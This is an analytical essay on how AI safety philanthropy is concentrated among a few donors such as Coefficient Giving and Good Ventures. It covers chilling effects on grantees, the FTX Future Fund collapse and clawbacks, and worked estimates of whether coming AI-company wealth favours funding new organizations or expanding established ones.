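A founder without contacts depends on a different mix of donors. The six funders that take applications from anyone expect to give about $142 million in 2026, and $109 million of it goes through SFF and Lightcone Commons. Tallinn put $34 million into SFF's round and offered $10 million to Lightcone. If Tallinn and Moskovitz both gave what they offered, they supplied about $78 million, or 55% of the openly available money, with Tallinn giving more than Moskovitz.

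### Research that suits the funder

A founder who expects one funder to decide the organization's future has good reason to propose what that funder already likes, even if the funder doesn't ask for it. Founders can look at past grants, talk to people who received them and quietly drop the idea that seems least likely to get funded.

Some kinds of work struggle to get funding from Coefficient. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours listed several in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, including most research on agent foundations (the theory of how an ideal agent would reason and act), which Coefficient had judged to be below its standard. 80,000 Hours added that Coefficient was "not infallible", so some of this work might still deserve money.

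The argument over conservative AI policy groups is better documented. Muehlhauser acknowledged that Good Ventures didn't think it was the right funder for some of this work. But he said other donors had millions of dollars for it, possibly tens of millions, and that his team had found few promising projects in years of searching. Habryka replied that the largest donor's reluctance gave founders a "large negative incentive" to avoid working with the political right. He also thought Coefficient's staff rarely met the people who could do such work well.

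Both explanations fit the shortage of good proposals. A founder who believes the main donor is closed to an idea won't apply, so the funder sees one fewer proposal. Good Ventures became more open to such work in October 2025, which allows a partial test. If its reluctance had been putting founders off, the number of serious proposals Coefficient receives from conservative groups should have risen since then, though growing political interest in AI could also explain a rise.

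Moskovitz has partly accepted the criticism. In the comments on *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024), he told Habryka that, based on Habryka's account of how people felt, "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he hadn't intended the effect and would try to reduce it.

### The price of criticism

Founders may also keep quiet about a funder's mistakes. Habryka argued that publicly criticizing Good Ventures or Moskovitz "could very much influence" whether a grant went through, and that criticizing Coefficient's staff carried a smaller risk. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has bluntly accused Coefficient of serving Anthropic, but it had already turned her down, so she had little to lose. She also says her group has other funders, including SFF.

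Muehlhauser had said that Coefficient was happy to work with its harshest critics. He later posted a colleague's list of times Coefficient's staff and grantees had criticized leading AI companies. The list wrongly included two journalists whose publication Coefficient had never funded, and the colleague corrected it. Even without that error, the list would not show whether grantees feel free to criticize Coefficient, since a grantee may readily criticize OpenAI and still hesitate to criticize the foundation that pays its salaries.

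Habryka's own experience is better evidence for Muehlhauser's side. In 2024 he told Moskovitz that the combined grants of Good Ventures and Coefficient were "quite bad for the world". Two years later, Moskovitz offered about $5 million for the first round on Habryka's platform. But Habryka was well known, and SFF had long supported him. A founder with six months' runway and only one likely funder takes a much bigger risk by criticizing that funder.

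Founders who stay silent leave no examples for either side to cite. One commenter in the Good Ventures discussion described what Coefficient's staff had been told, but wouldn't name sources, to keep their account anonymous. An anonymous survey of founders, run by someone who makes no grants, would be far more useful than another list of people who have criticized funders publicly.

Concentrated funding can also make the donor less candid. Moskovitz wrote that people used any extra detail as "additional attack surface area", so he would explain less. A donor who funds most of a field also receives most of its complaints, and each explanation can start another argument. When the donor explains less, founders have to guess why something was rejected, and may avoid more topics than the donor intended.

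### When one funder is wrong

Every funder misjudges some areas, but a mistake matters more when the funder provides most of the money. Suppose an area deserved 10% of the $566 million that funders gave in 2025, or about $57 million. If Coefficient gave it nothing and every other funder gave it 10% of their money, the area would receive $16 million. With ten funders of equal size, the same mistake by one of them would leave it with $51 million.

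Coefficient has described making a less extreme mistake of this kind. It was slow to act on its view that improvements in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, and in 2025 it was "playing catch-up". 80,000 Hours also thought Coefficient was probably giving too little to technical nonprofits, partly because it had struggled to hire grantmakers there. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been paying for some of this research, which Coefficient was glad about, but the fund was far too small to make up the shortfall.

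Several smaller funders could still make the same mistake if they shared the same assumptions. Many people in AI safety read the same research and know one another, so ten funders run by them would probably give less protection than calculated. The funders would still hire staff at different times and meet different applicants, and either difference might have helped here.

### The FTX collapse

In 2022 the field briefly seemed to have a second very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the main funder of the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June, it had spent $132 million across 262 grants and investments, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023). Fortune (2022) reported that it had awarded $160 million by September 1. Some of this money went to causes other than AI safety,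 including $10 million for a vaccine startup.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11. The fund's staff resigned and wrote in an open letter, quoted by Fortune (2022), that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Nobody seems to have published the total value of those unpaid grants.

FTX's new managers also wanted to recover money that organizations had already received, so they could repay the company's creditors. Their lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations and pursued the largest first. They collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to *FTX Examiner Report*, which quotes the examiner's findings. The lawyers also sent repayment demands to some organizations that had received less than $50,000.

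The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative returned all the money it had received from FTX, according to *BERI returns all FTX funds*. A comment on *habryka's quick takes* quotes a report by the UK's charity regulator, which found that Effective Ventures had returned $4,246,503. Repayment is hardest for a group that has already spent its grant. Habryka says that Lightcone Infrastructure had received around $4 million from FTX and had spent nearly all of it before the collapse. The US deadline for new claims has since passed, although *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* mentions a small risk for large recipients in other countries.

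The collapse also affected organizations that had never taken money from FTX. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Holden Karnofsky warned that if FTX stopped giving, Open Philanthropy would have to choose among many more applicants. It would then raise its bar for projects meant to improve the long-term future, and might give smaller grants to those it still funded. A new group that would have met the old bar could therefore be turned down.

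Open Philanthropy, another large funder, helped some of the people affected. It recommended $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees change careers and made separate grants to some of the organizations.

The Future Fund's regrantors independently chose what to support, but they all relied on one man's fortune. Moskovitz later wrote that when FTX appeared, "it felt like plurality was happening". Founders with grants from both FTX and Open Philanthropy were at least protected against losing all their funding at once.

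### Good Ventures changes its mind

Grantees can lose funding even when their donor still has plenty of money. In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said that rapid expansion had "stretched us too thin", because each new area took up a lot of its leaders' time. It wanted to concentrate on work its leaders believed in more strongly. Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, made the decision, and it said the decision didn't reflect the value of the grantees' work.

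A large donor that cuts 5% of its giving can remove nearly all the money from an area that has no other large donor. Habryka put Good Ventures' giving through Open Philanthropy at about $600 million a year. Five percent of that is $30 million, nearly as much as SFF recommended for all its grantees in 2025.

Good Ventures didn't publish a list of the areas it was leaving. Commenters identified several, including the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, and digital minds (whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally). With a list, other donors might have funded those areas sooner, and founders could have avoided asking for money that was no longer available.

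In the discussion that followed, Moskovitz gave a more personal explanation. He said each additional area caused him stress and used up energy, attention and political influence, which were "more finite than capital". He had disagreed with the results of too many grants to trust Open Philanthropy's judgment by default. He also wrote "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore" about the rationalists, a community centered on the forum LessWrong and many of its ideas about AI risk.

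Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the new policy went well beyond having fewer priorities. He described it as "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions". AI safety was still a priority, but it seemed that Open Philanthropy could no longer fund his organization's work on it. He wanted Moskovitz to let the staff judge whether that work reduced the risk from AI. Moskovitz replied that he had needed "broad strokes" because he had tried a more selective approach and it hadn't worked.

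Critics had also suggested that Moskovitz was mainly protecting his reputation. He replied that "PR risk" was far too narrow a description and that he felt responsible for what his money did, whether or not anyone else noticed.

Donors are entitled to care about that. One commenter at first felt that something was going wrong, but came to see the change as fairly healthy because projects would end up with supporters who wholeheartedly believed in them. That may work over several years, but a project whose only large donor has left needs to find a new supporter before its money runs out.

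In October 2025, Good Ventures became willing to fund digital minds work again. It also agreed to consider more conservative AI policy groups and some research on the long-term future, case by case for now. This reversal came more than a year after the withdrawal, by which time a new organization with ten months' runway and no other donor would have closed.

### Coefficient asks for other funders

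In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it and Good Ventures provided "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic money and asked others to "correct our blind spots and make new bets", an unusual appeal from a dominant funder. Coefficient had been turning toward other donors for a while. In March, Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, had described a "major change in our direction" as Good Ventures approached the spending rate its founders wanted.

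Coefficient estimated that the opportunities it recommended to outside donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spent on AI safety. It published no calculation, and it had an interest in attracting donors. If the estimate is right, though, Good Ventures was leaving some very good projects to other donors while funding weaker ones.

Some projects are worth more when someone other than the main donors pays for them. A European policy group benefits from visibly European donors, and a conservative group from conservative ones. According to 80,000 Hours, probably more than 20 think tanks outside the US didn't want to appear to be influenced by an American foundation.

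Many of Coefficient's top grantees also want to get only a minority of their money from any one source. This can make another donor's gift unusually valuable. Suppose a new group needs $400,000 and won't take more than half its budget from Coefficient. If it raises only $100,000 elsewhere, it can accept just $100,000 from Coefficient and is $200,000 short. Each extra dollar from someone else lets it take another dollar from Coefficient. But a founder with no other offers who followed this rule would have to turn down most of the available money and might never start.

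### What a large funder can do

Much of the concentration exists because Moskovitz and Tuna gave generously when few others did. Coefficient Giving was working on AI safety nearly ten years before its appeal, and its *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* points out that companies have relatively little commercial reason to fund such work. If the couple had given half as much, their share would have been lower and many organizations would never have started.

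Coefficient's long experience of seeing projects succeed and fail also gives it an advantage in judging new teams. Its past grantees include Redwood Research, Epoch AI and MATS. It also supported the development of Cybench, a test of AI models' hacking ability that developers now use before releasing new models. Coefficient chose to list these successes, so they don't show how often it was wrong.

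Habryka doubts that this expertise will last. In the conversation published by Chen, he said Coefficient's best grantmakers used to be part-time researchers who published their ideas, which kept them in touch with the field. He thinks Coefficient has "completely stopped doing that". This is an exaggeration, because Coefficient's staff still publish on strategy and answer critics in public, but outsiders can rarely read the reasoning behind a particular grant.

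One large funder also makes coordination easier. Its staff can see when five groups are planning the same project and nobody is working on a more important one. They can also refuse to fund a project that would damage the rest of the field. A commenter on the Good Ventures announcement thought that one of the big harms of FTX had been a rapid flow of money into things that made others look bad. The commenter wanted more donors but expected them to make such restraint harder. However, a dominant funder can also block a useful project that it wrongly considers harmful.

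The clearest advantage of a single large funder is the size of the commitments it can make. Coefficient could promise Resolution up to $160 million on its own. Ten funders with a tenth of the money each would have had to agree with one another to match that, which takes time, and the plan could have failed if one or two withdrew. This advantage mostly disappears for a first grant of $200,000, which many small funders can afford, so a field gives up least by having more funders for early grants.

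### More donors, or more names

Habryka wanted to build alternatives years before Coefficient's appeal. He says Coefficient's staff discouraged him from working on SFF and Lightspeed Grants, and declined to pay for Lightspeed's development. One commenter found that reasonable, since both mainly distributed Tallinn's money and he could pay. Habryka replied that Lightspeed was meant to attract more donors. Moskovitz said he was sorry if staff had dissuaded him.

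A new funder can bring in money from another donor or add people who make their own grant decisions, and it helps most when it does both.

| Change | Money from another donor? | Separate decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz gives through SFF and Lightcone Commons | No | Yes, by evaluators he trusts |
| Coefficient or Longview advises new donors | Yes | Only if donors sometimes overrule the advice |
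| A donor endows an independent grantmaker | No | Yes, once the money has changed hands |
| A funder matches other people's gifts | Yes, if those people would not have given anyway | Yes, if they examine the work themselves |
| GTR and Astralis give more | Yes | Yes |

Moskovitz's support made SFF's funding more diverse, since he and Tallinn backed different sets of grants in its 2026 round. But a founder who has upset Moskovitz gains less from a new funding round if Moskovitz is one of its largest donors.

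Advising new donors could bring in the most money but may add the least independence. Transformer warned that the new donors will correct Coefficient's blind spots only if they don't let Coefficient decide for them. Habryka predicts that many Anthropic employees will feel "pretty burned" once they realize that advisers didn't tell them about projects that they might find strange or that would anger another funder. He runs a competing platform, so he would benefit if donors distrusted their advisers. Donors can check his claim by asking an adviser for a list of serious projects it decided not to recommend, with reasons.

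Habryka suggested in 2024 that anyone bringing more than about $200 million should hire some of Coefficient's staff and set up a separate institution, because the staff who stayed at Coefficient would keep worrying about Moskovitz's reputation. Moskovitz hoped that other large donors would join Coefficient, and offered to leave its board. He argued that his influence came from the lack of other donors, not from formal control. If he is right, one more donor of similar size would change the staff's incentives more than a new board would.

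An endowment, meaning a large, permanent gift to an independent grantmaker, would protect founders if the donor later changed their mind, because the donor couldn't take the money back. Moskovitz once proposed this, but his team told him that critics would still hold him responsible for every grant. He had already seen this happen. In 2019 Good Ventures funded a group that later supported a controversial San Francisco district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz hadn't voted for the attorney, but people in the city blamed him. He may return to the idea if the field never gets enough other donors.

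Adding decision-makers also does little if one authority can overrule them all. Habryka says that in 2026 SFF's management blocked all Speculation Grants to advocacy organizations, affecting about 25 groups and between $3 million and $10 million. About 40 Speculators could otherwise have approved grants to those groups.

Some people also have roles at more than one funder. Lowe Lundin runs the Transformative AI Fund and evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety program. Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz have each evaluated for both SFF and Lightcone. They may be excellent judges, but if Lundin turns a founder down at one fund, Lundin's opinion at the other is not an independent second judgment.

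GTR does better on both counts. Its money comes from a German technology investor, it has its own small staff, and it accepts applications from anyone. It expects to give only about $10 million a year, roughly 1% of Coefficient's planned total, so it can't replace Coefficient's funding if a whole area loses it. Each year it could still make fifty first grants of $200,000, including some to founders whose ideas Coefficient has rejected.

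## The case for funding new organizations before more money arrives

The field's dependence on a few donors may ease soon, because Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged shares worth many times what AI safety funders give in a year. Several funders conclude that donors should start new organizations now, before that money arrives. Their argument has four steps:

1. Donors will probably give much more within a few years.
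2. The organizations that exist today can't use all of it well.
3. A new organization needs time, as well as money, before it can use large sums.
4. So a dollar that starts an organization now does more good than a dollar that starts one later.

Coefficient Giving agrees, writing that money an organization receives today is worth more than money arriving in two years. It has acted on similar reasoning in global health. According to EA Funds, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, partly because it expects other donors to follow.

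Many people who make this argument also raise or distribute money for new organizations. EA Funds, for example, published its version while raising money for the Transformative AI Fund. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but few of its supporters have a reason to look for its weaknesses.

### Where $37 billion to $100 billion comes from

The best-known estimate of the coming money is in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026), by Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff added up three pools of wealth. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% of OpenAI was worth about $220 billion. Anthropic's co-founders had pledged 80% of their wealth, or about $90 billion if they owned 13% of a $900 billion company. Employees' pledges and the company's match added perhaps $60 billion. If donors gave away 10% of this $370 billion each year, they would give $37 billion.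 If both companies doubled in value and donors gave 15%, they would give $111 billion a year, which Ransohoff rounds to about $100 billion.

The estimate of assets has held up well. At Anthropic's offering price, the founders' and employees' pledges and the match come to about $178 billion, compared with Ransohoff's $150 billion. The 10% annual payout rate matters most, because plausible rates differ widely. Ransohoff considers it conservative, since foundations pay out 5–9% a year and donor-advised funds 20–25%. But Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) quotes Nick Allardice of the charity GiveDirectly, who says the ultra-wealthy give about 1.2% of their assets a year. At that rate, $370 billion would yield only $4.4 billion a year.

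The higher rates apply to money that donors have already put into a foundation or fund, and the 1.2% rate applies to wealth they still own. The second row of the table therefore uses 5% for the OpenAI Foundation, 1.2% for the founders and 20% for employees, assuming their pledges reach donor-advised funds. The last column shows what share would have to go to AI safety to match the $1.85 billion that the field's funders expected to give in 2026.

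| Assumption | Given per year | Share needed to double AI safety funding |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% of everything | $4.4B | 42% |
| A different rate for each pool | $24B | 8% |
| 10% of everything | $37B | 5% |
| 15%, after both companies double in value | $111B | 1.7% |

In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, thought a giving rate of 10% was "not a crazy assumption", while Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, pointed to historical rates of 1–1.5%. But Reich also thought that donors who expect AI to bring abundance within 10 or 20 years have a reason to give faster, because they should expect fewer good uses for charity afterward.

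Early giving has been slow. Reich said the OpenAI Foundation had pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, which is less than half a percent of its stake. A new foundation needs time to hire staff, so the rate should rise. Berger suspects that the foundation will eventually have to follow the rule requiring private foundations to pay out 5% a year. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which is newer than Ransohoff's estimate, has no such minimum, according to eNCA's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026).

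Other causes will compete for the money. Anthropic has already committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effect on jobs, and its fund may add to that (Olson 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). The Center for Global Development's series *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* includes a post titled "We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively" and another proposing a big expansion of vaccination in poor countries. Even so, AI safety would need only a small share of the money to double its funding if donors give at anything like 10%, though it would need an implausibly large share if they give at the historical rate.

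### How much existing organizations can take

Ransohoff calculates that $50 billion a year would pay for 5,000 think tanks the size of the Institute for Progress. Ransohoff also acknowledges that American charities already receive about $600 billion a year and could probably absorb another $50 billion "without much trouble". But there are too few organizations that these particular donors would want to fund.

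Some existing AI safety groups clearly have room to grow. When Coefficient appealed for more grantmakers, Scott Alexander named five groups that he thought could each use another $10 million: Palisade Research, Apollo Research, METR, MATS and the Tarbell Center (comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*). Coefficient's latest grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI are larger, averaging about $29 million a year each. To spend another $1.85 billion a year on grants of that size, funders would need to find 64 recipients. The established groups could take much more money, but probably not an extra $1.85 billion a year.

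Expanding existing organizations can't fill every gap. Coefficient Giving compares AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators, and finance, which has independent auditors. An existing research group that started auditing AI companies might have to audit its own clients or partners, so a new organization may be better for work that depends on independence.

### How long it takes to use $5 million a year

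At the costs in the earlier runway example, $5 million a year pays for about 31 people and some computing power.

| Organization | Started | Later size | Time to reach $5M a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 2022, as a team in another nonprofit | Spent $8.2M in 2024 | About two years |
| Apollo Research | 2023, with eight people | About 40 people by 2026 | Probably two to three years |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | Spent $2.9M in 2024 | Below $5M in its fourth year |
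| Resolution | 2026, with existing teams | $160M approved at the start, $108M of it unconditional | Possibly less than a year |

The spending figures come from tax data in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* and *Redwood Research Group Inc*. METR raised $13.6 million in 2024 and had $5.4 million left at the end of the year. That would cover about eight months at the same rate of spending, so it could be a sensible reserve, but it also shows that a fast-growing group may be unable to spend money as fast as it raises it.

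Two to four years is a reasonable guess for a team that has to hire most of its staff. A group that spends heavily on computing could get there sooner, because it can buy computing power much faster than it can hire researchers. None of these figures shows when the groups began to use the money well, which is harder to measure than the number of people hired. A count of 31 hires, for example, doesn't show whether the last ten were worth hiring.

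On this estimate, an organization that starts in December 2026 will become able to use $5 million a year sometime between late 2028 and late 2030. Most of Anthropic's shareholders will be free to sell by mid-2027, so even organizations founded today will be too small for the first gifts. This supports starting soon, but donors who want to give large sums in 2027 will still have to rely mainly on existing groups.

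The prospect of more money arriving is a reason to give now, but not a reason to favor new groups. If each doubling of the field's funding does the same amount of good, a dollar given today does three times as much good as one given after funding has tripled, whether it goes to a new group or an old one. A donor who holds AI shares also has to consider how their value might change. The Anthropic founders' pledge roughly tripled in value between February and November 2026, and another rise like that would cancel the advantage of giving early, but the shares could just as easily fall.

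### Scarce founders and scarce judgment

Money can't start an organization if nobody suitable wants to run it. Coefficient Giving says that "top talent is the bottleneck to progress". If there are too few good founders, an extra million dollars of seed funding may go to a less able founder or lead a good researcher to become a mediocre manager.

Ryan Kidd, who helped build the training program MATS, argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field creates much of this shortage itself. He says researchers get higher status, better pay and easier access to advisers, so people who could start organizations do research instead. Applications to MATS are growing 80% a year, but the number of researchers it places in the field is growing only 25% a year. At that rate, the number would be six times as large after eight years. Kidd wants the field to grow 10- to 100-fold in that time, which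 would take growth of 33% to 78% a year. EA Funds likewise argues that more people would become founders if they could count on early money.

Easy money could also attract people who care more about the funding than the problem. eNCA quotes Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell, who says nonprofits tend to change their programs to suit "where the money is". A weak safety organization has no customers to lose, so it can survive for years while employing people a better group might have hired. Geneva Global, which advises philanthropists, says most of the social sector doesn't need more startups. It would rather see similar groups merge and proven work expand.

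Kidd isn't convinced that growth will lower quality, because most capable people are still outside the field and funders can keep high standards for later grants or cut funding if quality falls. But funders can do this only if they can tell which groups are weak, and many have little time to look. A critic of *AI safety undervalues founders* raises the more serious concern that the most obvious examples of AI safety founders are the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. Whether those companies have made the world safer is one of the most disputed questions in the field. The critic also wants more people to start organizations, but thinks the best ones came from founders who wrote a lot and came to understand the problem well.

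Funders also need grantmakers to choose among the founders. Coefficient expects each new AI grantmaker to give away at least $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million. At those rates, giving away another $1.85 billion a year would take between 19 and 62 more grantmakers. Hazell estimates that there are only 30 to 60 in the whole world, and Coefficient routinely hires fewer than it planned.

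Caleb Parikh, who ran the LTFF until it closed, argued in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the shortage of "evaluator hours" is a smaller problem than the shortage of people who notice neglected considerations. Sixty new grantmakers with the same views as the current ones would fund more projects without correcting the current grantmakers' mistakes.

Coefficient and Parikh could both be right, because a field can lack both the staff to investigate ordinary proposals and the insight to recognize unusual ones. If so, a donor could do more good by paying capable people to choose grants than by adding money to a fund whose staff are too busy. Early grants can also help, since some recipients will learn enough to judge the next founders.

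### Ten new organizations or one established team

Suppose a donor has $10 million. An established team would have a 90% chance of using it well and would otherwise waste it, so on average it would do $9 million worth of good work. The donor could instead start ten organizations with $1 million each. Suppose seven fail and the other three achieve nothing useful for three years, but each can then use $5 million a year of other donors' money as well as the established team uses money today. Those three would spend $30 million over the following two years.

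Those other donors would have given the $30 million to someone anyway. If existing organizations were by then so well funded that each extra dollar did half as much good, they would have produced $15 million worth of good work with it. The new organizations produce $30 million worth, so starting them adds $15 million worth of good work. The table changes one assumption at a time. These failure rates are invented, because nobody has published real ones for AI safety.

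| Case | Ten new organizations | One established team |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $15M | $9M |
| Eight of the ten fail | $10M | $9M |
| Nine of the ten fail | $5M | $9M |
| Later money has a 50% chance of arriving | $7.5M | $9M |
| The survivors have only one useful year | $7.5M | $9M |
| Existing groups would use later money 70% as well | $9M | $9M |
| Existing groups would use later money 90% as well | $3M | $9M |

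The new organizations come out ahead even if eight of them fail. They lose this advantage if existing groups can use later money more than 70% as well as the established team uses money today. The comparison therefore depends most on how much less established organizations achieve per dollar as they grow. Redwood will help show this because its new grant averages at least $35 million a year, about twelve times what it spent in 2024. If its work remains nearly as good per dollar, expanding proven teams will look much better than it does in the starting case.

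The established team may also use its $10 million to build the capacity to spend more later. If it could then use an extra $10 million a year well for two years, the same calculation would give it another $9 million of value, for a total of $18 million, which is more than the value of the ten new groups.

A few extraordinary successes could change the result in the other direction. Berger told Asterisk that perhaps 1% of the bets in a portfolio produce all of its value. At those odds, ten new organizations have less than a 10% chance of producing a big success, and a donor would need to fund 69 for an even chance. A large funder can do that, but someone with $10 million would have to make much smaller grants or give through a fund.

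Coefficient moved toward creating new grantees as it came to expect very powerful AI sooner, because it wasn't getting good applications for many of the projects it considered critical, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialized auditors. If no established team is willing to do such work, a donor can't get it done sooner by making one of them bigger. When a suitable team does exist, it seems the better choice if very powerful AI is only a few years away, since a new group that needs three years to become useful would miss important decisions made in two. Starting the project inside the existing team could save the months that new founders would spend setting up a legal entity and hiring their first staff.
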